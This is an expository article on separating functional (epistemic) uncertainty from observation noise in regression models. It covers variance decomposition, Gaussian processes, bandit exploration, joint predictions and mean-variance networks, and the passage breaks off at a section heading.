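# Functional uncertainty and observation noise in learned regression models, and what the difference means for sequential decisions

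## The two sources of uncertainty in a regression prediction

Regression is the task of predicting a number from a set of inputs, such as the strength of a concrete mix from its recipe or the temperature in a room from the position of the thermometer. A learned regression model, whether a straight line or a large neural network, fits an input–output relationship to past measurements and applies it to new inputs. Its predictions can miss for two reasons. The fitted relationship may be wrong because there were too few measurements or they were taken at inputs far from the one being predicted. Even if the relationship is right, measurements may scatter around it because the instrument is imprecise or the same input does not always give the same output. More measurements help correct the fitted relationship but do not reduce this scatter. The difference matters when the predictions are used to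 decide what to try or measure next.

### The additive noise model

Statisticians usually write the situation as

y = f(x) + ε

where x is the input, f is a fixed but unknown function, y is the measurement and ε is a random error that averages zero. Functional uncertainty is uncertainty about the value f(x). Observation noise is the scatter of y around f(x), which remains even for someone who knows f exactly. Most of the machine-learning literature calls the first epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice. Engineers tend to write "aleatory".

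In their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

Noise is homoscedastic if its size is the same for every input, and heteroscedastic if its size changes with x, as when a sensor grows less precise at high temperatures. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, use the additive model to distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals, which reports of "error bars" often confuse. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value f(x) with probability 95%, while a 95% prediction interval should contain the next measurement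 y with the same probability. The prediction interval has to be wider because y includes noise. A physicist who studies a process through a noisy instrument needs the confidence interval, while someone who will be paid according to the next reading needs the prediction interval.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 95 in 100 of its 95% prediction intervals should contain the measurement. But calibration on average doesn't guarantee calibration at each input. Sluijterman and colleagues construct a case in which the noise level varies with x but the model assumes it is constant. The model's 68% intervals contain 65% of the points overall, yet they are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

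### Splitting the variance

Variance is the natural measure of uncertainty for much of this subject. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that it follows from a choice of loss. If a forecaster makes a single guess and is scored by squared error, the best guess is the mean of the forecaster's beliefs, and the expected loss is the variance of those beliefs. With a logarithmic loss on stated probabilities, the measure would be entropy instead.

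Total predictive variance splits exactly into a functional part and a noise part. Fix an input x, take the data so far as given, and let μ be the mean prediction, the average of f(x) over all the functions still in play. The error of the prediction is then a sum of two pieces:

y − μ = (y − f(x)) + (f(x) − μ)

Square both sides and take the average. The two squared pieces give two variances. The cross term is zero, because for any given f the second piece is a constant and the first averages out to nothing. What is left is the law of total variance:

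Var(y) = Var(E[y|f]) + E[Var(y|f)]

The first term on the right is the functional variance, the spread of f(x) across plausible functions. The second is the expected noise variance. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) states the same identity with model parameters in place of f, the form neural-network papers use.

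The simplest example has no input. Suppose f is a single unknown number, such as the difference between an object's true weight and its labeled weight. The prior for f is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading equals f plus independent normal noise with variance 1. In this normal model, the precisions (the inverses of the variances) of the prior and the readings add. Each is 1, so after n readings the total precision is n + 1 and the functional variance is 1/(n + 1). The variance of the next reading is 1 + 1/(n + 1).

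| Readings so far | Functional variance | Noise variance | Variance of next reading | Functional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1% |

When functional variance falls from 1 to 0.01, the variance of the next reading only halves. After nine readings, the 95% interval around the estimate is ±0.62 for the true weight and ±2.06 for the next reading.

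The last column is also the correlation between the prediction errors for any two future readings. Both predictions use the same estimated weight, so their errors tend to have the same sign. The main warning in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) to engineers who assess the reliability of structures is that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent that an analyst would otherwise treat as independent. After nine readings, for example, the average of the next hundred has variance 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. An analyst who treated the hundred readings as independent, each with variance 1.1, would get 0.011, which is ten times too small. A forecast for one reading at a time does not include this correlation, so it cannot be used by itself to separate the two sources of uncertainty.

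The two parts are separate terms in a sum, but the functional variance depends on the noise variance. With noise variance s² in place of 1, the functional variance after n readings is s²/(s² + n). At s² = 4, nine readings reduce it to 0.31 instead of 0.1. Noisier readings reduce it less, so *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, lists lower noise as an indirect way to reduce the epistemic part. Nemani and colleagues write that the noise variance has nothing to do with the epistemic uncertainty in their linear-regression example. This is true only once the distribution over the parameters is fixed, and the noise level helps determine that distribution.

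The example also assumes that the noise variance is known, which it seldom is. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering. Wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the model of the random load also reflects limited knowledge and improves with data. The law of total variance still holds when the noise variance is unknown, because its second term averages the variance over its plausible values. However, extreme readings become more likely than they would be under a normal distribution with the same total variance.

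### Gaussian process regression

In Gaussian process regression, the unknown is a function rather than a single number. The split between the two sources of uncertainty is easiest to see in this method, and researchers usually use it as the reference when evaluating neural networks. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With the common squared exponential kernel, values at nearby inputs are almost identical, and the covariance falls towards zero as the distance between inputs grows. The modeller sets the rate of this fall through a length scale.

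After measurements at some set of inputs, with noise variance σ², the functional variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the covariances between f(x) and the function values at the measured inputs, K holds the covariances among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the amount by which the data have lowered it. For the variance of the next measurement, one adds σ². The measured values y appear nowhere in the formula. With the kernel and noise level fixed, functional variance depends on where the measurements lie and how noisy they are, whatever they turned out to be.

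The weight example carries over directly. Let the prior variance, the noise variance and the length scale all equal 1, and take n readings at a single input. At distance d from that input, the functional variance is

1 − (n/(n + 1)) · exp(−d²)

At d = 0 this equals 1/(n + 1). One reading lowers it to 0.5 at the point measured, 0.82 one length scale away, and 0.99 two length scales away. With unlimited readings at that point, it would fall to zero there, but only to 0.63 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away. Beyond two length scales, the readings provide almost no information about f.

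Far from the data, the functional variance returns to its prior value and the mean prediction returns to the prior mean. Nemani and colleagues regard this as a great advantage of the method, since unfamiliar inputs automatically receive uncertain predictions. But the variance rises only as far as the prior allows, so a modeller who guessed the amplitude of f too low will get overconfident predictions in these regions, where there are no measurements to correct the guess. The noise term stays at σ² everywhere if the model assumes constant noise. If the noise depends on x, its level far from the data is also an extrapolation.

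To show the practical value of the split, Nemani and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to 50 noisy samples from a known function of two inputs, with a noise variance that varies with the inputs. Separate maps of the two components show where further sampling would improve the prediction, whereas a map of the total predictive variance shows only where the variance is high or low. New measurements will help where the functional part dominates, but anyone relying on a prediction in a region dominated by noise has to plan for the scatter.

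### Where the boundary lies

Whether scatter in the data counts as noise depends on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it through more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The same uncertainty can therefore be epistemic in one model of a system and aleatory in another.

Adding an input to a model can turn observation noise into uncertainty about the function f. Suppose the readings of a workshop scale have a noise variance of 1, of which 0.75 comes from changes in room temperature that nobody records. For a model whose only input is the load, all of this variance is observation noise, and more weighings will not reduce it. If the model also receives the temperature as an input, the noise variance drops to 0.25. The other 0.75 came from the scale's dependence on temperature, which is now an unknown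 part of f that the model can gradually learn from weighings on warm and cold days. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same effect in classification, where two overlapping groups of points become separable once a second feature is available. They add that extra features generally raise epistemic uncertainty while lowering aleatoric uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

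More information reduces noise on average, but not in every case. *JUCAL* gives an exception from property sales. A few features of a listing may put the chance of a sale near zero. Learning that the property is a penthouse on Park Avenue may move that chance towards one half, which makes the outcome less predictable.

Authors disagree about what to call the scatter that a missing input causes. Nemani and colleagues give a model only one of the two inputs that generated its data, and they count the resulting error as epistemic because it comes from a defect in the model's form that a better choice of inputs would repair. Hüllermeier and Waegeman would call it aleatoric until the second input is added. The classification depends on what is held fixed. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, draw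 the boundary according to the experimental apparatus at hand. An observer with full measurements of a coin's physical state could predict a toss with better than even odds, even though coin tosses are the textbook example of chance. In the additive model, ε by convention includes whatever remains undetermined once x is fixed.

The choice of model also affects how much uncertainty is attributed to noise. Suppose the truth is the curve f(x) = x² between −1 and 1, measured without noise, and an analyst fits a straight line plus noise. With unlimited data spread evenly over the range, the best line is flat and uncertainty about its slope and height vanishes. The fitted noise variance settles at 4/45, or about 0.09, although the true noise is zero, because the noise term absorbs the curvature that the line cannot fit. This is misspecification, which means that the true process lies outside the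 model's assumptions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count doubt about the right class of model as epistemic in principle, but note that almost every method ignores it and measures only the uncertainty within the chosen class. A small functional variance therefore means only that little uncertainty remains among the functions the model allows.

Even when the inputs and model are fixed, "more data" is ambiguous. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small counterexample to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data removes. All training measurements come from one input, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. At a second input, a hidden bit fixes the outcome. Data from the first input carry no information about the bit, so the uncertainty at the second stays at its maximum however much of this data is collected, but a single measurement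 at the second input removes it. In a noisy variant where a small fraction η of the data does come from the second input, a sample much smaller than 1/η hardly reduces the uncertainty. The Gaussian process with its floor of 0.63 at distance one behaves similarly. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected, which also bears on rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty. More data can therefore reduce functional uncertainty if the data come from informative inputs.

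### Decisions in sequence

When a model's predictions guide the collection of its own data, the agent must choose where to measure. In each round, the model predicts the outcome of each available action, the agent takes one and observes the result, and the model updates on that result. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of finding the hottest place in a building by activating battery-powered sensors one after another. These are called "bandit" problems after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payout rates can learn about them only by playing.

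Regret measures performance in such problems as the loss relative to the best available action. In round t it is f(x*) − f(xₜ), where x* is the best input and xₜ the chosen one, and cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds. Regret excludes observation noise, so an agent that picks the hottest place has no regret for that round even if it gets a low reading. Bayesian regret is the average regret over problems drawn from the agent's prior.

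An acquisition rule is the score an agent uses to choose the next input to measure. An upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted mean, so an input can score highly either because its predicted value is high or because little is known about it. Expected improvement is the average amount by which f(x) would exceed the best value found so far, with any shortfall counting as zero. Thompson sampling draws one plausible function from the model's current distribution and takes the action that would be best if that function were true.

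In the version of Srinivas and colleagues, the upper confidence bound uses the standard deviation of f alone. Consider two inputs, A and B, with equal predicted means. At A, the functional variance is 0.01 and the noise variance is 1. At B, they are 0.25 and 0.01. The functional standard deviations are therefore 0.1 at A and 0.5 at B, so the rule selects B, where a measurement would reveal more about f. If a programmer supplied the total standard deviation by mistake, the values would be 1.005 at A and 0.51 at B, and the rule would select A. It would keep selecting A indefinitely, because measurements there never bring the total below 1.

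The same mistake is easy to make with Thompson sampling, as an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows. An agent chooses among three arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. It has pulled the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. A greedy agent would stay with arm 1 and probably never find out whether arm 3 is better. Thompson sampling chooses arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each arm is the best.

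The variance of the next pay-out could not have guided that choice, because it is 0.24 for the first two arms and 0.245 for the third. The third arm's functional variance is 0.031, about 128 times that of the others. Russo and colleagues caution that the agent must sample a plausible success rate for each arm rather than a plausible pay-out. An agent that sampled pay-outs and broke ties at random would pull the clearly inferior second arm in about 27% of rounds, and more data would never reduce that share to zero.

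Functional uncertainty should guide exploration because a measurement is worth making only if it can change later choices, and it can do so only by changing beliefs about f. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, singles out epistemic uncertainty as the kind useful for exploration for this reason. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that a learner who samples wherever total uncertainty is high may use up its measurements in places where only the noise is large. The risk of a single outcome, however, depends on both the error in f and the scatter around it. Suppose the nine weighings described earlier average zero and a next reading below −2 would do damage. The total variance of 1.1 gives a 2.8% chance of such a reading. The noise alone would give 2.3%, and the functional variance alone less than one in a billion.

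## What a predictive distribution can and cannot reveal

Many learned regression models output only a distribution for the next measurement y. Even if that distribution is perfect, an agent cannot tell from it alone how much of the variance is functional and how much is observation noise. The agent can recover the functional variance from a joint prediction for two measurements at the same input, provided that their noise is independent.

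### One prediction fits every split

Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Decoupled PFNs*, prove the negative result with a short argument. Fix an input x and the data so far, and suppose that the predictive distribution for y is normal with mean m and variance s², written N(m, s²). Pick any number a between 0 and s². Let f(x) have the distribution N(m, a), and let the noise ε be independent of it with distribution N(0, s² − a). A sum of independent normal variables is normal, and both means and variances add, so

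f(x) + ε ~ N(m, a + (s² − a)) = N(m, s²)

The prediction for y does not depend on a, so every division of s² between functional uncertainty and observation noise gives the same prediction. The prediction therefore cannot identify the division.

Two models can give the same predictive distribution for the next reading but update differently after it. For example, models A and B both predict N(0, 1.25), but A has functional variance 0.25 and noise variance 1, while B has functional variance 1 and noise variance 0.25. If the reading is 2, model A assigns a fifth of the deviation from the predicted mean to the function and moves its estimate of the function to 0.4. Model B assigns four fifths to the function and moves its estimate to 1.6. The predictive variance for the following reading is then 1.2 under A and 0.45 under B.

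Bergna and colleagues apply the result to prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets to take some observed points and output the Bayesian predictive distribution for a new one in a single pass. Training scores the network by the log probability it assigns to the noisy outcome, and the exact predictive distribution gets the best possible score. Even a perfect score leaves *a* undetermined, so more training on this objective doesn't help. The synthetic prior does define a split of the variance, through the law of total variance, but training only requires the network to output the total.

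*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) makes the same point about classification, where a predicted class probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from the model or from an ambiguous case.

The proposition applies to one input and one dataset at a time. Bergna and colleagues note that it does not rule out using additional assumptions, structure across inputs, or direct supervision. The simplest assumption is a known noise variance, which one can subtract from the total. An assumption about the shape of the noise can also help. Suppose the prediction has two equally likely normal peaks, at 0 and 10, each with variance 0.01. The total variance is 25.01. If the noise is normal, its variance cannot exceed 0.01, because more noise would make the peaks wider, so nearly all of the total is functional. Without that assumption, the two peaks could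 come from noise that takes two values.

If the noise has the same variance everywhere, comparing predictive variances across inputs can help separate functional uncertainty from noise. At an input with thousands of readings, almost all of the predictive variance is noise. If the predictive variance is 1 there and 1.8 at a new input, the functional variance at the new input is about 0.8. This inference fails under heteroscedastic noise, because the new input might be noisier. Bergna and colleagues use direct supervision, training a network on synthetic functions whose noiseless values and noise levels they know.

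### Calibrated intervals can hide a wrong split

Calibration checks compare predictions with measurements of y, so they have the same ambiguity. Suppose that model B splits the variance correctly at a large number of inputs, but an analyst uses model A. The 95% prediction interval is ±2.19 under both models and contains 95% of the measurements. But the analyst's 95% interval for f(x) is ±0.98, which contains the true value only 67% of the time. Checking more inputs would not reveal this error if each input is measured only once.

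*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with an example about X-rays. For each scan in a large group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. The forecast is calibrated in both cases, and the data look the same if each scan has only one label. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan distinguishes the cases, because the two doctors would disagree on about half of the scans if all were ambiguous and on none if all were clear.

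Ahdritz and colleagues build a stronger standard on this idea. Their models predict a mixture of outcome distributions, which must match the mixture of true distributions across the inputs that receive the same prediction. If it does, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those inputs, whatever process generated the data. The general standard requires many labels per input, but two are enough to approximate the guarantee for a variance-like measure of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be used for outcomes that happen only once, such as a patient's recovery.

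*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for models that predict pairs of responses. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the covariance between the two predicted responses equals the variance of the true probabilities around the model's prediction. Both papers consider discrete outcomes and define epistemic uncertainty as the differences among inputs that the model treats alike. This definition includes errors that a Bayesian posterior misses when its assumptions are wrong.

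When the straight line was fitted to unlimited noiseless measurements of x², the model's functional variance was zero and its estimated noise variance was 4/45. But two measurements at the same x would be identical, so the covariance of their errors around the flat line is 4/45 over the whole range. This equals the errors' full variance, so none of it is noise. Johnson and colleagues show the same failure in practice. Given plenty of data, an ensemble of networks and a Gaussian process classifier with an unsuitable prior both had little estimated uncertainty about probabilities that were wrong, while the estimated uncertainty of a model trained on pairs matched its actual error.

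### Two readings at the same input

A marginal prediction gives a distribution for one outcome at a time. A joint prediction gives a distribution for several outcomes together, including their correlations. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate the difference with two coins. One is fair. The other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way, and heads and tails are equally likely. The marginal prediction for a single toss is 50% heads for both coins. The joint predictions for two tosses differ:

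| Two tosses | Fair coin | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% |

To get as many heads as possible, an agent should toss the second coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. Over 100 tosses, this yields about 75 heads on average, compared with 50 from the fair coin alone. The marginal predictions give no reason to choose one coin over the other for the first toss.

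If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, a toss of either coin has variance 0.25. The covariance between two tosses is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the other. The same calculation works for regression. Two readings at one input are y₁ = f(x) + ε₁ and y₂ = f(x) + ε₂. If the errors are independent of each other and average zero for any given f, all the terms that involve them vanish:

Cov(y₁, y₂) = Var(f(x))

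If a model predicts a variance of 1.25 for each of two readings at the same input and a covariance of 0.25 between them, the functional variance is 0.25 and the noise variance is 1, as in model A. Model B would give a covariance of 1. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the covariance matrix for any number of readings with normal noise. The functional variance appears in every entry and the noise variance only on the diagonal. The covariance argument requires neither normality nor a known noise level. For readings at two different inputs, the covariance between the readings equals the covariance between the two function values.

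The covariance between two measurements at the same input equals the functional variance only if their noise is independent. The workshop scale has a noise variance of 1, of which 0.75 comes from a room temperature that nobody records. Two weighings a minute apart share the same temperature, so their covariance is the functional variance plus 0.75, and the temperature effect is mistaken for uncertainty about the function. Weighings on days with unrelated temperatures would not have this problem.

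The covariance also includes uncertainty about f(x) that more data of the kind now being collected cannot reduce. In Young's example, a hidden bit determines the outcome at an input that the training data never cover. Two measurements there would always agree, so their covariance equals the variance of each, and all of the uncertainty is functional. Young calls this uncertainty "mechanism-reducible" because removing it requires a different way of collecting data, and uses "sample-reducible" for uncertainty that more of the same data would remove.

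A model that predicts one outcome at a time can still supply a joint prediction if it accepts new observations as input. The joint prediction is its prediction for y₁ multiplied by its prediction for y₂ after y₁ is added to the data. Model A moved its estimate by 0.4 after an observation that differed from its prediction by 2, a ratio of 0.2. If the distributions are normal, multiplying this ratio by the total variance of 1.25 gives the covariance, 0.25. This is consistent with the proposition of Bergna and colleagues, which holds the dataset fixed, whereas this calculation compares predictions from two datasets.

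### De Finetti's theorem and the endless average

Two readings are enough to find the variance of f(x). Recovering its whole distribution takes an unlimited number, and the justification is a theorem that the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s. It concerns infinite sequences that are exchangeable, which means that reordering the observations does not change their joint probability. De Finetti proved that any such sequence is a mixture of independent draws. There is a hidden quantity θ with some distribution π, and given θ the observations are independent and identically distributed:

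P(y₁, y₂, …) = ∫ P(y₁|θ) P(y₂|θ) ⋯ π(dθ)

For repeated readings at one input, θ consists of the function value f(x) and whatever else determines the noise distribution. A modeller does not have to specify θ in advance, because the joint predictions imply it. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) emphasize a later addition to the theorem, that θ is a function of the infinite sequence. Anyone who had seen every future reading would know θ, so uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about future readings.

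As readings accumulate, their independent errors cancel and their average converges to the function value f(x). Before any readings arrive, the variance of the average of K readings is the functional variance plus 1/K of the noise variance. The table compares models A and B with a forecaster who has only the marginal predictions and treats the readings as independent.

| Readings averaged | Variance under model A | Variance under model B | Variance if treated as independent |
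|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.025 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 1.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

A multi-step rollout draws a long series of simulated readings at x from a model, feeding each one back as data before drawing the next, and averages them. Repeating the rollout gives a sample of plausible values of f(x).

The theorem applies to a learned model only if its imagined readings are exchangeable, and a network can ignore the order of its inputs without meeting this condition. Mittal and colleagues give a small counterexample with outcomes 0 and 1. The first two outcomes are independent, each 0 with probability 1/3. The third is 0 with probability (y₁ + y₂)/2, which doesn't depend on the order of the first two. If the first outcome is 1, the second is 0 with probability 1/3, but the third, averaged over the possible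 values of the second, is 0 with probability 5/6. In an exchangeable sequence these two probabilities would be equal, because swapping the second and third outcomes would not change the joint distribution. A rollout from such a model still produces an average, but de Finetti's theorem does not guarantee that the spread of that average is a posterior distribution.

### What one-step prediction loses

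Mittal and colleagues also calculate how much information a forecaster loses by predicting future readings separately. Their one-step forecaster predicts every reading from the original data, while their multi-step forecaster adds each reading to the data before predicting the next. Both use the same, exactly correct model, so none of the loss comes from modelling error. The expected difference in the log probability they assign to the readings is the sum of the mutual information between each reading and the earlier ones, which measures how much the earlier ones reveal about it.

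In the normal case the sum has a simple form. If r is the ratio of functional variance to noise variance, the loss over K future readings is

½ [K ln(1 + r) − ln(1 + Kr)]

measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. With r = 1 and K = 10 this is ½ (6.93 − 2.40), or about 2.27 nats. The multi-step forecaster typically assigns the actual series a probability density about ten times as high. With K = 1 the loss is zero, so a test on single outcomes cannot detect it.

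In the weighing example, the ratio starts at 1. After nine readings it is 0.1, and the loss over the next ten readings falls to 0.13 nats. The loss from one-step prediction is therefore largest at the start, when an exploring agent has the most to learn.

A second theorem shows that this loss of information can also reduce reward. An agent that has only a one-step predictor must run Thompson sampling by drawing a plausible next reward for each arm, noise included, which is the mistake Russo and colleagues warned against. Mittal and colleagues prove that in some bandit problems this version's Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. Correct Thompson sampling has regret at most of order √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

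Two arms are enough for the proof. The first arm always gives a reward of 0. The second gives a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and noise variance 1, and the agent already knows that mean exactly. It should choose the second arm every time. Instead, it draws a reward from N(1, 1) in each round and chooses the first arm whenever the draw is negative, which happens with probability 0.159. Each mistake reduces the expected reward by 1, so the expected regret is about 159 after 1,000 rounds and 15,900 after 100,000. More experience doesn't lower the error rate, because the agent has nothing left to learn about either arm. Averaging several draws before each choice would lower it, to 2.3% with four draws and practically zero with a hundred.

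An agent that always chooses the option with the higher mean does well when the spread is noise, but can fail when the spread reflects ignorance. Suppose an arm's next reward has the distribution N(−0.5, 1), the alternative always gives 0, and there are 100 rounds to play. If all the variance is noise, the agent should never pull the arm. If all of it is functional uncertainty, one pull reveals the arm's value. That pull loses 0.5 on average, but the agent can then keep the arm if its value is positive and drop it otherwise, which gains an average of about 0.2 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a net gain of about 19. The best first move therefore differs between the two cases even though the marginal prediction is the same, so no rule based only on this prediction can get both right.

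### Joint predictions and the quality of decisions

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) extends the two-coin example to a bandit with K arms. All but one are fair coins, and the last always gives the same result, but the agent doesn't know in advance which one. The best plan is to try that arm first. An agent guided only by marginal predictions cannot identify that arm, so it needs a number of rounds proportional to K to find the best policy, even though its prediction for every arm is perfect.

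Correlations matter in one-off choices too. In another example from the same paper, a service recommends two films to a viewer who is equally likely to be one of two types, and it succeeds if the viewer likes at least one. The first film is almost certain to please one type and the second film the other, so each has a 50% chance with an unknown viewer. Two other films have a 62% chance each. Ranking by individual chances selects the latter pair, but the viewer likes neither of those films about 13% of the time, whereas the first pair almost always includes a film the viewer likes.

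Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that decisions based on optimal marginal predictions can be no better than random guesses. The smallest version of their construction has two outcomes that are certain to be equal, both +1 or both −1. The agent bets on one outcome and either for or against the other, and earns 1 if the two bets cancel and 0 if they do not. Because the outcomes are equal, betting against the second one always earns 1. An agent that treats the outcomes as independent expects 0.5 from either choice, so it chooses at random and averages 0.5. In larger versions of the problem, random choice does fairly well, so the loss is smaller than the result suggests. With ten outcomes, random choice earns 0.9, and the best possible is 1.

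Accurate joint predictions, by contrast, guarantee good decisions. Wen and colleagues measure their error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log probability lost by using the approximate distribution instead of the exact one. For any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the predicted outcomes, an agent that maximizes expected reward under the approximation falls short of the best achievable by at most

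√(2 × KL divergence)

A divergence of 0.005 nats limits the shortfall to 0.1. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, the full range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound holds for every decision problem of this kind, so an agent may do much better than the bound in a particular problem.

For bandits, where actions affect later data, Wen and colleagues analyse a version of Thompson sampling that uses only imagined outcomes. The agent samples τ rounds of outcomes for all K arms, infers plausible success rates from them and picks the arm with the highest. If its joint predictions over those τ rounds are within ε nats of exact, its regret after T rounds is at most

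√(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

The first term is the usual bound for exact Thompson sampling. The rest comes from the finite horizon and imperfect predictions. With ten arms, the horizon must reach 5,000 rounds before its contribution falls to 0.1 per round. The theorem therefore shows that joint predictions are sufficient, but it does not give a practical number of samples. It also assumes rewards of 0 or 1. Wen and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for unbounded noise, the usual case in regression, but do not prove it.

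They prove that joint information matters even to a learner judged only on its marginal predictions, if it discards its raw data and updates a summary instead. To keep its total prediction loss within ε nats of the best possible, the summary must retain all but ε nats of the information in the data about future outcomes jointly. For example, a learner that stored only N(0, 1.25), the prediction Models A and B share, could not determine whether a reading of 2 should move its estimate to 0.4 or to 1.6.

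Trained networks also show the gap between the two kinds of prediction. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues compared seven methods on synthetic classification problems with two inputs. The methods' average divergence from the true probabilities ranged from 0.122 to 0.130 for single outcomes and from 0.947 to 1.375 for ten outcomes together.

Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues which argued that joint likelihoods add little in practice to marginal ones. The choice of test inputs may partly explain why others have found joint scores more informative. *Evaluating high-order predictive distributions in deep learning* (2022) shows that, when testers draw inputs at random, the number of outcomes they must score together to tell good uncertainty estimates from bad ones rises steeply with the number of input dimensions. Random points in a high-dimensional space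 are far apart, so their function values are almost uncorrelated. For a Gaussian process with unit prior variance, unit length scale and standard normal inputs, the average covariance between function values at two random points is 0.58 in one dimension and 0.004 in ten. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing two random inputs and repeating them to fill a batch of ten, so that each batch contains several outcomes at the same input.

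## Deterministic networks that predict a mean and a variance

A common way to get uncertainty from a regression network is to have it output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. Such a network is deterministic if it makes no random draws, so the same input always gives the same μ and σ². These two numbers describe one measurement at a time, so they alone are not enough to determine how much of the variance comes from functional uncertainty. Depending on how the network was trained, σ² may estimate the observation noise alone or the total predictive variance.

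### One loss, two minimizers

Training usually minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a normal distribution. For one measurement y this is, up to a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first term. Suppose the measurements that share a given network input have mean m and variance v. Their average loss is

½ log σ² + (v + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²)

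The best μ is m. For any μ, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

σ² = v + (m − μ)²

With the right mean, then, the best variance is v. With a wrong mean, it also includes the squared error of the mean.

If all the training data come from one function f, the measurements at x scatter around a single value f(x), and v is the noise variance. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) states this and adds that the loss does not capture epistemic uncertainty. At inputs with no data, the loss places no direct constraint on either output. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) shows this with noisy data from the curve x·sin(x) between 0 and 10. The fitted mean was almost perfect in that range, but the predicted variance was too small there and did not rise outside the range, where the mean was wrong.

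The result changes if the network is trained on many functions and receives some context points from each one along with x. The measurements that share a network input then come from every function that could have produced that context. Their variance v is the variance of y given x and the context, which equals the functional variance plus the expected noise variance.

In the weighing example, the true noise variance is 1. A model fitted to n readings of one object outputs their average as its mean and their mean squared deviation from that average as its variance, which is 1 − 1/n on average. If a network is instead trained on many objects drawn from the prior, it outputs a variance of 1 + 1/(n + 1).

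| Readings | Variance output, trained on this object (average) | Variance output, trained on many objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The two outputs differ most after one reading, when an exploring agent most needs an estimate of its uncertainty, and are almost the same after 99 readings.

### Poor fit recorded as noise

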